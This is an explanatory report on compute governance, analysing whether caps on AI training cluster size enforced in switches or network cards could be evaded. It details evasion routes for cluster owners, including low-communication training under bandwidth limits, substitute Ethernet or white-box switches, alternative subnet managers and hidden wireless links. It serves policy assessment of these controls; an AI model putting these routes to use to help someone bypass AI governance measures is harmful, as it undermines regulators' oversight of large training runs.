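# Can limits on AI cluster size enforced in network switches be avoided by building a different network?

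## How do the chips in a training cluster communicate?

A training cluster is a group of AI chips that work on one model at the same time. These chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, such as the NVIDIA H100. Developers need many of them because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory and would take too long to train on one chip. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, estimates that 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about 200 gigabytes, and that training often needs four to ten times that amount. A Rubin chip, from NVIDIA's newest generation, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA's specifications. One mid-range chip would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the word fragments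 that a language model reads.

The chips must exchange data throughout training, and some researchers think this need offers a way to control it. The most advanced developers typically train on very large clusters, for example of more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Governments may want to stop actors they do not trust from building such clusters because they worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems. Chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. A cap on cluster size would target the largest training runs without restricting smaller ones or the everyday work of answering users. The cap could be enforced in the network, but O'Gara and colleagues also consider enforcing it in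 the chips themselves or in the software that manages a cluster. They discuss expiring licences and location checks as separate controls.

### One training step

Training repeats a cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to predict the next token at every position. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is a number that measures how the error would change if that parameter changed. Chips usually add up the gradients from several portions of text, called mini-batches, before they combine their gradients with each other and update the parameters. A full batch for a large language model contains between one and ten million tokens.

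Avesani and colleagues work through the cycle with a model the size of GPT-2, which has about 128 million parameters and fits on one chip. Eight chips each hold a full copy of the model. In each step, every chip processes two mini-batches of 32,768 tokens, for a total of 524,288 across the group, and computes its own 256-megabyte set of gradients. All eight chips need the combined gradients, so they run an operation called AllReduce, which combines the eight sets and gives every chip the result.

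Eight chips can sum their gradients by passing them around a ring. Each chip cuts its gradients into eight pieces, and as a piece comes by, the chip adds its own values and passes it on. The finished pieces then go around once more so that every chip gets the full sum. For *p* chips and a payload of size *M*, each chip sends 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, which is 448 megabytes for eight chips and a 256-megabyte payload. If each chip instead sent its gradients directly to the seven others, it would send about 1.8 gigabytes. In a ring, the amount each chip sends never exceeds twice the payload, however many chips join.

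However, the number of rounds grows with the number of chips. A ring of 1,024 chips needs 2,046 rounds, and each round has a fixed start-up delay. Communication software can also arrange the chips as a tree, which takes about 20 rounds but tends to crowd the links near the root. Rings are therefore better for large transfers and trees for small ones. Both delay and data rate matter to training, and a network can be poor in either.

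### Two networks

The chips exchange this data over two networks. The scale-up network joins a small group of chips in one server or rack with very fast links. In NVIDIA systems these links are called NVLink, and dedicated NVLink switches let every chip send data to every other chip in the group at full speed. The scale-out network joins servers or racks into a cluster. It consists of network cards, which connect each server to a cable, and switches, which forward data from one cable to another.

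The short reach of passive copper cable confines most scale-up networks, the fast networks that link chips, to a single rack. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026), which argues for optical links, puts that reach at only about one metre at current signalling rates.

NVIDIA publishes reference designs, which are blueprints for customers who build clusters. The one for the GB300 NVL72 rack, in NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, connects 72 chips by NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction. Each chip also has a network card with 800 gigabits per second to the scale-out network. Eight bits make a byte, so this is 100 gigabytes per second, or one ninth of the NVLink rate. (Many published NVLink figures add both directions together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists totals of 600 gigabytes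 per second for the A100, 900 for the H100 and 1,800 for the B200.)

The gap is about as wide in the Rubin generation. NVIDIA's technical article lists 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second of scale-out capacity for each Rubin chip and 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink, though its product page lists 3 terabytes for NVLink. If both NVLink figures combine the two directions, as NVIDIA's did for earlier chips, NVLink is between seven and nine times as fast as the scale-out network in each direction.

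Scale-out networks usually have two layers of switches. Servers plug into "leaf" switches, and "spine" switches connect the leaves. The GB300 design uses 32 leaf and 12 spine switches to connect 576 chips. *Network Fabrics*, part of a reference design NVIDIA (2026) published in April, specifies 128 leaf and 72 spine switches for 9,216 Rubin chips in eight-chip servers. So a cluster has far fewer switches than chips, which is one reason switches are an appealing place to enforce a limit.

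Both main types of scale-out network rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA). With ordinary internet protocols, data passes through each server's operating system, which copies it several times and takes up processor time. RDMA lets the network card move data directly between the memories of two machines, and in AI clusters the card can read and write the chip's own memory. InfiniBand provides RDMA through its own cards, cables and switches. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) provides it over Ethernet, the standard technology of office and data-centre networks. The current version of RoCE wraps the data in normal internet packets so that Ethernet equipment can route it. RoCE's performance depends on how the operator configures the network and handles congestion.

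Some network cards, called SmartNICs or data processing units (DPUs), have their own processors and can filter, encrypt or slow traffic independently of the server. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists traffic shaping, encryption and the collection of network statistics among the tasks of its BlueField DPU. In the NVIDIA designs described here, however, the DPU connects the server to the storage and management network. Gradients travel through separate cards on the compute network, so a limit that ran only on the DPU would not affect them.

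A cluster that only answers users may need much less networking. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, for servers with eight B300 chips, says that a buyer who will only run finished models can leave out the compute network, because one chip can hold a model of about 120 billion parameters. That advice does not apply to the largest models. Madhavan and colleagues simulate models of up to 13 trillion parameters that read prompts of up to a million tokens, and these need chips in several racks to respond quickly. A limit on cluster size could therefore slow providers of the largest models without affecting those that run smaller ones.

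### What each kind of parallelism sends

Developers can divide training among chips in four main ways, and usually combine several. The table gives sizes from Avesani and colleagues' GPT-2 example, which does not include a figure for expert parallelism. Activations are the intermediate results that one layer of a model passes to the next.

| Kind | What the chips send | How often | Usual network |
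|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model (256 MB) | Once per step | Scale-out |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, and later their gradients, between neighbouring stages (50 MB each way) | Once forward and once backward per mini-batch | Scale-out, over short paths |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations inside a layer (50 MB per AllReduce) | Four times per layer per mini-batch | Scale-up |
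| Expert parallelism | Activations of single tokens, to and from the chosen experts | Two exchanges per expert layer in each pass | Scale-up, with overflow to scale-out |

In data parallelism, the arrangement in the example above, each chip has a copy of the model and processes different text. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, saves memory by dividing the parameters, gradients and optimiser data (the records that the update rule keeps) among all chips, as *ZipCCL* (2026) explains. This adds traffic, because chips must fetch each layer's parameters from one another before they can use them.

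In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. Each chip sends modest amounts of data, and only to its neighbours. If data arrives late, the next chip sits idle, so developers split each mini-batch into smaller pieces to keep all the chips busy. This doesn't change the total amount of data sent.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, and no chip can continue until all the chips have combined their partial results in an operation called an AllReduce. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four AllReduces per layer. With the timings that Avesani and colleagues assume, the forward pass needs one every 1.5 milliseconds. In a ring of eight chips, each chip must send about 88 megabytes in that time. This takes a tenth of a millisecond at 900 gigabytes per second, but almost 0.9 milliseconds,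 more than half the interval, at the scale-out rate of 100 gigabytes per second. Chips that have such links are also much faster than the timings assume, which would make the interval shorter. This is why developers keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so tokens must be sent to their experts and back. This takes two exchanges, and in each one every chip may send data to every other.

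Sources give different but compatible accounts of how heavy this traffic is. *HybridEP* (2025) compares expert parallelism with data and pipeline parallelism, which produce less traffic. It calls expert parallelism particularly sensitive to the network and unsuited to links between data centres, since traffic grows with the number of experts that each token uses. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that expert parallelism needs far less communication than tensor parallelism, and accepts some overflow from NVLink to InfiniBand. However, that paper deals with answering users, which involves no backward pass. Expert traffic therefore falls between tensor-parallel traffic and the lighter data and pipeline traffic, and it is the kind most affected by the boundary between NVLink and InfiniBand.

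A typical large run uses tensor parallelism within each server or rack, and pipeline and data parallelism between servers or racks. A limit that leaves the links within small groups of chips fast but slows the links between groups therefore mostly slows the traffic that needs the least capacity.

### Bursts, waiting and the length of a run

Average traffic understates the capacity a training network needs, because chips send little while they compute and then all send at once, as fast as the links allow. In the data-parallel example, each chip computes for about 0.62 seconds per step, at the speed Avesani and colleagues measured on one chip, and then has 448 megabytes to send. Averaged over those 0.62 seconds, this is 0.7 gigabytes per second, less than one per cent of what a modern scale-out link can carry. But a link with exactly that capacity would take another 0.62 seconds to deliver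 the burst, doubling the length of each step.

Chips can hide part of the delay by sending the gradients of the last layers, which the backward pass finishes first, while they still work on earlier layers. Only the final mini-batch of a step produces finished gradients, and its backward pass lasts about 0.21 seconds, so on the slow link the chips still wait at least 0.41 seconds. This wait is called exposed communication. Because training is synchronised, one slow link or server can also hold up the entire cluster.

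Exposed communication lowers model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak computing rate that goes into useful training arithmetic. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.) MFU stays well below 100 per cent even on an excellent network, because chips also wait for their own memory and for other stages of the pipeline. In the example, the slow link lengthens the step from 0.62 to 1.03 seconds, which would reduce an MFU of 40 per cent to 24 per cent.

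The effect on a whole training run follows from a short formula:

**T = C / (N × P × u)**

Here *T* is the training time, *C* the total number of operations in the run, *N* the number of chips, *P* the peak rate of one chip and *u* the MFU. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. NVIDIA rates a Rubin chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. With 10,000 of these chips and an MFU of 40 per cent, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 72 days.

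At an MFU (*u*) of 24 per cent, the training run takes about 120 days. A slower network changes only *u*, and the cluster's owner can make up for a lower *u* with more time or more chips. About 6,700 more chips would bring the run back to 72 days, provided that the larger cluster does not reduce *u* further.

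## How would a limit in the network cap the size of a cluster?

Proposals to cap cluster size through the network divide the chips into small groups called pods. Chips in a pod exchange data at full speed, but the pod's connection to everything outside it is very slow. Researchers call this cap on the data rate between pods an interconnect limit. A pod can still serve users, because questions and answers are short pieces of text. But it cannot contribute much to a large training run, because it would have to exchange gradients for the whole model with other pods.

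The three main designs differ in which equipment enforces the limit and who can change it. Both differences affect whether a builder could avoid the limit by using a different network.

### Three designs

The oldest design is the fixed set, which Gabriel Kulp of RAND, a US research organisation, and colleagues introduced in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips come assembled in a pod, and each is authorised in advance to connect only with the others in that pod. A hardware root of trust, a small protected circuit that performs security checks, confirms that nobody has altered the connections. If someone changes the chips' firmware (their built-in software) or attaches more chips, the pod should detect this and stop working.

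Nobody, including the regulator, is meant to change a fixed set of chips after assembly. But chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators regularly have to replace some. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to update the list of permitted chips. If there is, whoever approves repairs could also enlarge the pod.

The adjustable cap limits how many other chips each chip can communicate with, rather than assigning it to a predefined pod. A variant limits each chip's total data rate instead. Each chip has a secure cryptographic identity, and two chips check each other's identities before they exchange data. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to the cap. The chips check the cap periodically and cut connections if that body has lowered it. This design would suit a licensing system in which an approved owner may build a larger cluster.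 However, it requires a secure way to send new caps to chips that customers already own, and O'Gara and colleagues do not know whether this can be done without creating a weakness that a moderately well-funded owner could exploit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a version for chips already in use. Special network equipment would connect each pod to the rest of the data centre, with a physical selector that either limits the connection to about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) or allows the normal rate, for example 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Inspectors could check the selector during random visits or through security cameras, without seeing the models or data on the chips.

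The parties to an agreement would set this limit and could change it by changing the equipment. Scher and Thiergart consider this flexibility useful if the rules change, but also a weakness, because a country that leaves the agreement could quickly restore its cluster. They rate the design as highly feasible within two years.

| Design | What enforces the limit | Who can change it | What it needs |
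|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | The pod itself | Nobody after assembly, except perhaps for repairs | New pods with a root of trust and tamper detection |
| Adjustable cap | Each chip, by checking the others | A regulator or other trusted body | Chips with cryptographic identities, and a secure way to update the cap |
| Retrofitted limit | Network equipment at the edge of each pod | The parties to the agreement | New network equipment, inspections and cameras |

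It is not settled which components should enforce the fixed set or the adjustable cap. With a cooperative owner, cluster management software would be the easiest choice because it already holds detailed information about how the cluster is connected. But the owner runs that software, and O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether it could enforce a restriction without allowing cheap workarounds. Clusters also differ in layout and mix equipment from several suppliers.

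A different problem with enforcement in switches or network cards is that each device receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. A switch can easily limit the data rate on its own ports but can't count the chips in a cluster. Encrypted links might solve this, but they would move much of the enforcement into the chips.

A limit between groups of chips also has fewer points to defend than a limit on every chip, which helps both the regulator and an owner trying to evade the limit. With data parallelism, the groups only need to share averaged gradients. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices might be enough to carry these gradients between groups, whereas other mechanisms would require the owner to compromise every device.

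### The DPU prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) report in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the hardware firm Amodo built a prototype of the retrofitted kind of limit this year. It uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays, which are shelves in a rack that each hold a few chips.

In the NVIDIA designs covered above, gradients bypass the DPU, so a DPU could limit training only if the builder routed the compute network through it. A DPU would also have no effect on NVLink, which connects the trays within a rack. In a rack with 72 chips on NVLink, limiting every tray's network card would still leave a pod of 72 chips.

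Amodo Design has also tested DPUs on a harder task, computing a short digital fingerprint of every packet on a 400 Gb/s link so that inspectors could later check what data had passed. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, using its built-in encryption hardware, reached only about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to cross the DPU's memory twice. Amodo concluded that this DPU was unsuitable. An interconnect limit needs much less processing, since the equipment only has to measure the amount of data and hold back the excess.

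### A limit for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart work out an example limit for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. For most of the training run, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 H100 chips, so Scher and Thiergart use a pod of 128 chips. A pod of that size contains 16 servers with eight chips each, so it still needs a fast scale-out network inside it.

In each training step, a pod must send its gradients and receive the average from all pods. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this requires moving 812 gigabytes in each direction, at two bytes per gradient. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way.

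Ordinary training requires about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as answering users with text. Meta's published results show 16 chips reading prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second, so the 128-chip pod would read about 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so each token can be identified with 17 bits, and the pod needs to receive about 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s). Writing answers is slower and needs only 17 KB/s.

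But an owner who wanted to evade the limit would use low-communication training, in which each pod works alone for many steps and then shares a compressed result. Based on published experiments, Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could send 100 times less data in each exchange and exchange data 100 times less often. They acknowledge that this adjustment is rough. The compression result came from fine-tuning, in which developers adjust an already trained model, and the two savings may not simply multiply.

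| Traffic for one pod of 128 chips | Amount | Required rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 812 GB each way every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | 8.12 GB each way every 620 seconds | 13.1 MB/s |
| Reading prompts | 40,000 tokens per second | 85 KB/s |
| Writing answers | 8,000 tokens per second | 17 KB/s |

Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction, to slow even low-communication training by a factor of about 100 while leaving enough capacity for text. At that rate, pods would need 18 hours to exchange the results of about 10 minutes of computation. Scher and Thiergart present this limit as an illustration and say that a real one would require discussions with developers.

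A substitute network is one built from equipment that does not enforce the limit. Based on the same published figures, it would have to carry about 1 GB/s, or 8 Gb/s, per chip (131 GB/s divided among 128 chips). This assumes that a central server collects and averages the gradients. If the pods used a ring instead, each would send almost twice as much, or about 16 Gb/s per chip, which is still only 4 per cent of a 400 Gb/s link.

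Bursts raise the required bandwidth somewhat. Suppose each chip has a link of only 100 Gb/s and sends its share of the gradients, about 12.6 gigabytes, after all computation has finished. The transfer takes one second and makes the 6.2-second step about 16 per cent longer. This estimate ignores congestion and assumes that traffic inside each pod remains fast, but it suggests that a substitute network could be much slower than the original and still be good enough for data parallelism between pods.

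For low-communication training, the substitute network could be slower still. Scher and Thiergart note that their limit is below the speed of standard Ethernet, which usually carries at least 1 Gb/s. A single Ethernet link shared by a whole pod could carry more than nine times the 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s) in their low-communication case. They also worry that a hidden wireless link of 500 Mb/s, similar to a 5G phone's, could let a pod take part in distributed training, so they suggest placing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

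### Pipeline parallelism between pods

Pods could also use pipeline parallelism and exchange activations instead of gradients for the whole model. For each token, Llama passes 16,384 numbers of 16 bits from one layer to the next, and training sends a gradient of the same size back. Together, these are about 31,000 times the size of the 17 bits that identify the token. This ratio is much smaller than the 1.5 million for ordinary data parallelism. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously estimate the ratio at 1,000 or more.

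Scher and Thiergart test the limit on an owner with 128 pods of 128 H100s who claims to be answering users but is training a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with one section in each pod. The model has narrow connections between layers, so each token requires sending only 5,000 numbers between pods. A link of 125 KB/s can then carry 12.5 tokens per second. Compression and similar methods might raise this to 1,250, which they describe as about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training speed of 2.6 million tokens per second.

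This comparison overstates the effect of the limit, because Llama is a much smaller model. If every pod held a section as large as Llama, each token would require 128 times as much computation, and the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second on a perfect network. The limit would then slow the run by a factor of about 16 with the assumed compression, or about 1,600 without compression.

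The run would still be impractical on these chips. At 1,250 tokens per second, processing a trillion tokens would take 25 years, compared with about a year and a half on a perfect network. But the example shows a weakness in the limit that grows with the size of the model. Scher and Thiergart note that much larger models have only modestly larger activations, so communication increases more slowly than computation. A limit that makes data parallelism impractical may therefore do much less to slow a very deep pipeline.

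### Loading the model

A strict limit also hinders legitimate work. Llama's parameters take up as much space as its gradients, so loading them into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would solve this by allowing the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

Such an exception need not undermine the limit if someone other than the owner controls how long it lasts. A five-minute window would allow fewer than 50 ordinary training steps. An owner could use each window to combine the results of low-communication training, but each pod could complete about 28,000 steps in the 48 hours between windows, far more than the 500 or fewer between combinations in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite. Alternatively, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest having inspectors check the model on a server they trust before it enters the pod.

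### How low must the limit be?

O'Gara and colleagues list the right pod size and data rate as an open research question. Researchers have published specific numbers since 2024, but the numbers differ widely, and faster chips have already made the first proposal outdated.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin base a newer estimate on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, which gives 1.4 MB/s for a rack of 72 chips, 11 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed for 128 older chips. After a small test on two servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s, and they find that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. By their estimate, a busy rack would exceed both limits, but they would let an owner negotiate a higher one by showing that legitimate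 work requires it.

The gap in bandwidth between training and answering users has also narrowed. On the newer figures, ordinary training needs about 134 GB/s each way, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering users. If low-communication methods cut this by a factor of 10,000, as in the Llama example, training would need 13.4 MB/s, only about ten times as much as answering users. A limit high enough not to affect legitimate use would then slow training by a factor of about ten, whereas Scher and Thiergart aimed for 100. Better compression of text could widen the gap again somewhat, and they expect a token could take less than one bit.

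Lucid Computing, a company that plans to build a limiter, proposes a much higher threshold in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. It would limit a rack of 72 chips to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s), or about 14 Mb/s per chip, which is almost 1,800 times what the 2024 proposal allows. The company estimates that a rack could read up to 450,000 tokens per second, which would require 5 to 6 MB/s including encryption and formatting. Requests with many images could raise this to 60 MB/s, about half the proposed limit.

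A limit this high would not by itself stop the low-communication version of the Llama run, which needs only 13.1 MB/s. Lucid Computing aims only to prevent the training of models much larger than those the pods are meant to serve, and it relies on two further obstacles. The first is the size of such models. Training its example, a model with 60 trillion parameters, would require about 480 terabytes of memory. A rack has 13.5 terabytes of the chips' own fast memory, so one copy of the model would have to be spread over 36 racks, which would have to exchange activations constantly. The second is a special router that would send every incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so that one pod could not reliably send data to another.

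Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would slow training by a factor of at least 350. This estimate is tentative because the company used an AI model to produce the analysis, and nobody has yet built or attacked the design. The factor falls to as little as 25 if the owner can choose which pods to place behind each router.

The Llama figures cast doubt on the company's further claim that the limit and the router would prevent efficient training of smaller models across several pods. If each pod holds a complete copy of the model, all the pods need the same update, and it doesn't matter which pod receives which request. The required 13.1 MB/s is also well within 125 MB/s. Newer chips would finish their steps sooner and so need more bandwidth, but the requirement could increase ninefold and still fit.

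The US government has also used network speed as a threshold, but to identify powerful clusters rather than restrict them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the revoked US executive order required cloud providers to report clusters with more than 100 Gb/s of networking and a computing rate above 10²⁰ operations per second. That network threshold was 100,000 times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest for preventing joint training.

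The hardware is also at different stages of development. Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. For on-chip circuits that meter computation, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to reach widespread use. Fixed sets and adjustable caps that depend on new chip functions would probably take about as long. The retrofitted limit seems closer to what Ansari calls "near-term", which means it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. It would not necessarily be secure, however. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software version trivially spoofable because it runs on machines that the owner controls.

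Even a secure limit would not restrict some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so most of the computation resembles answering users. Developers can also have models generate text for later training. Pods could generate these answers and text separately without exceeding the limit.

### When does a substitute network defeat the limit?

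A builder who wants a larger cluster could leave out the switches or network cards that enforce the limit (the governed equipment) and connect the chips with a substitute network. This would defeat the limit, but only if the chips work without the governed equipment, the builder can obtain a replacement and tolerate the loss of speed, and nobody notices.

Whether the chips work without the governed equipment depends on where the check takes place. If the chips themselves block data exchange with chips outside their pod, the limit applies whichever switch connects them. But the chips would have to control every route by which data can leave. O'Gara and colleagues note that data can also pass through the server's main processor, though probably more slowly, so restricting NVLink alone would be incomplete. With the retrofitted limit, the chips are ordinary and will work on any compatible network.

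A governed part is easier to replace if it follows an open standard, as Ethernet equipment does, than if only the chip's manufacturer makes it. Replacement is also easier when fewer parts are needed. NVIDIA's reference design uses 200 switches for a cluster of 9,216 Rubin chips, and a builder who wanted the same speed would have to replace all of them. For low-communication training, one ordinary Ethernet link per pod might be enough.

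An owner judging whether a substitute network is fast enough would compare it with the limited network, since the unrestricted one is not available. Suppose the limit would make training 100 times slower. A substitute that halved the chips' useful output would still be 50 times faster than the limited network, and the owner could make up for the loss with twice as many chips or twice as much time. For a regulator to rely on the limit, any substitute would therefore have to be so much worse than the unrestricted network that the run became too slow or too expensive.

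If the limit is only a feature of the network equipment and no inspector ever visits the building, the owner can replace that equipment with little risk of discovery. Scher and Thiergart have in mind a treaty between governments, in which the owner may have the resources of a state, and they call for random inspections, cameras and monitoring of the supply chain for network equipment. Their limit needs all three because chips already in use do not enforce pod boundaries, and an ordinary Ethernet link is fast enough for the low-communication training they describe. Inspectors would therefore have to find every undeclared cable and radio.

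## Which switches and network cards can be replaced?

A builder can replace most of the network equipment in an AI cluster with other companies' products. The main exception is the NVLink switch, which NVIDIA's chips need for fast traffic inside a server or rack. But NVLink switches connect at most 72 chips in the racks described above, so a limit enforced only in those switches could not stop anyone from building a cluster of thousands of chips. A cap on cluster size has to cover the scale-out network, where substitutes are much easier to find.

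### InfiniBand switches

An InfiniBand switch forwards data using tables it receives from a program called the subnet manager. According to NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand, this program finds every device in the subnet (a network under one manager), gives each device an address and sets the routes between them. It repeats the search regularly to detect changes. It also divides the subnet into partitions, groups of devices that may exchange data. Every ordinary packet contains a partition number, and the receiving card or the switch next to it discards packets with the wrong number.

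These functions come close to what a cap on cluster size would need. Unlike the individual switches and cards that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, the subnet manager has a map of the whole subnet. It could count the network cards and refuse to connect more than a permitted number. In NVIDIA's recent designs, each chip has its own card on the compute network, so the card count would be a fair estimate of the number of chips. If routers joined several subnets, somebody would have to add up their counts.

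NVIDIA's guide also describes a file that lists every permitted device and connection. The subnet manager can exclude any device it finds that is not in the file. NVIDIA proposes this because a compromised card could report a false identity. But the operator writes the file, and the operator's software sets the management keys, which are secret numbers that control who can change a device's settings. These protections are meant for cloud companies that rent servers to customers they do not trust. A regulator would need to protect the same settings from the cloud company.

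The owner can also choose a different subnet manager. According to Misguided Engineering's *Subnet Manager*, a set of unofficial technical notes, the program can run on a switch, for networks of up to 2,048 nodes; on an ordinary server as OpenSM, which needs no licence; or as part of UFM, NVIDIA's licensed management software. An owner could avoid a limit in one of these programs by installing another, unless the switches accepted only an approved manager.

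Replacing the switches with other InfiniBand switches would be harder. The compatibility list in NVIDIA's UFM manual names NVIDIA's own models. The list does not rule out other makers, but a builder should not count on finding another maker's switch at current speeds. The builder could use Ethernet instead, because the chips pass their data to a network card, and NVIDIA sells its ConnectX-7 cards for both InfiniBand and Ethernet. The builder may then lose SHARP, a feature that lets NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches help combine gradients.

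### Ethernet switches

Ethernet is already the more common choice for new AI clusters. In 2023, InfiniBand had about 80 per cent of the market, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026). By 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, the market research firm Dell'Oro Group reports in *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026).

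InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, helped by NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, but Ethernet kept about two-thirds of the market, according to Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026*. A limit that covered only InfiniBand would therefore miss most new clusters, even if nobody tried to avoid it.

An Ethernet switch controls the data rate of its own ports, the priority of traffic and the response to congestion, and it does not need a central program like the subnet manager. It may learn the addresses of distant machines from neighbouring switches, but an address doesn't show whether it belongs to an AI chip or a storage server.

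The operator's management software usually has more complete information. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility*, a list of requirements for cloud companies, includes reporting which switches connect each server to the core of the network and which NVLink group the server belongs to. This information helps software place jobs on nearby chips. It would be weak evidence for a regulator, because the operator supplies it and a "switch" in the report may be a logical group rather than a physical device.

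#### Open switch software

The manufacturer's software is also easier to replace on Ethernet switches. Many large operators buy "white-box" switches, which can run someone else's operating system. The best-known open system is SONiC (Software for Open Networking in the Cloud), which Microsoft uses in its Azure data centres. A standard interface lets SONiC control switch chips from different makers. SONiC also supports the congestion controls that RoCE needs.

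In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) describe a Japanese cluster that uses this approach. It connects 800 H100 chips through 24 Edgecore switches, which contain Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip and run SONiC. They designed the cluster to continue training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens within four months. It ranked 49th in the June 2025 TOP500 list of supercomputers and was the only system in the top 100 with a fully open networking stack.

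The cluster is good evidence that NVIDIA's chips work with other suppliers' switches and switch software. It is weaker evidence about the largest clusters, because it has fewer than 1,000 chips and the results come from a single project. It also depends on NVIDIA's NVLink to connect the eight chips in each server, and all the cards on its compute network are NVIDIA ConnectX-7s.

The owner of a white-box switch can change or replace its operating system, so a limit written into that software would offer little protection. The switch chip or its protected firmware would have to enforce the limit instead. The regulator would then need switch chip makers to cooperate, and there are fewer of them than switch brands.

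#### Other vendors' switches

NVIDIA's reference designs allow other companies' switches. Cisco (2026) publishes a version of the GB300 NVL72 design for up to 1,152 chips in 16 racks. Customers can choose between two Cisco switches for the compute network, one with Cisco's Silicon One chip and the other with NVIDIA's Spectrum-4. Both have 64 ports of 800 Gb/s and use the same optical modules and cables.

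For 576 chips, Cisco's recommended layout and NVIDIA's design both use 32 leaf and 12 spine switches, so a builder could swap one kind of switch for the other without redesigning the network. In the largest version, a simpler layout with one link per chip needs 41 switches but 2,304 cables, so keeping the cables when replacing the switches would save much of the installation work.

Commercial switches can also connect far more chips than this. In a two-layer network, each leaf switch can use half of its *k* ports for chips and the other half for spine switches. Each spine switch can connect *k* leaves, so the network can join *k*²/2 chips at full speed. A Tomahawk 5 has a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports of 400 Gb/s. Two layers of these switches could connect 8,192 chips, using 128 leaves and 64 spines.

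Broadcom's newer Tomahawk 6 has twice the capacity. With 256 ports of 400 Gb/s, the same calculation gives 32,768 chips and 384 switches. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026) reports Broadcom's statement that Tomahawk 6 can support clusters of more than a million accelerators, but cautions that this is a vendor's claim and not an independent test. Clusters of that size would need at least one more layer of switches. Port count is not the obstacle, though congestion and failures may be.

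#### How many suppliers are there?

Several large companies sell Ethernet switches for AI clusters. Celestica led in sales in the second quarter of 2026, followed by NVIDIA, Arista and Cisco, according to Dell'Oro figures in Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. NVIDIA and Celestica together had nearly half of the market in 2025.

There are fewer independent suppliers than switch brands, because some brands use other companies' chips. Edgecore's switch in the Japanese cluster contains a Broadcom chip, and one of Cisco's two models contains an NVIDIA chip. Broadcom, Cisco, NVIDIA and Marvell develop Ethernet switch chips. If these four agreed to build in a limit, many switch brands would have to adopt it or find other chips. All four are American, so a US rule could cover them more easily than a rule could cover every switch maker.

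Such a rule would still leave Chinese suppliers. In its report on a Dell'Oro forecast for AI cluster switches, the trade publication Converge Digest listed Huawei, Celestica and NVIDIA as the market leaders for 2024. This suggests that a builder in China could get fast switches without an American brand. But a sales ranking does not show who made the chips inside those switches or how well the switches perform in NVIDIA-based clusters. Export rules for network equipment also affect what such a builder can buy.

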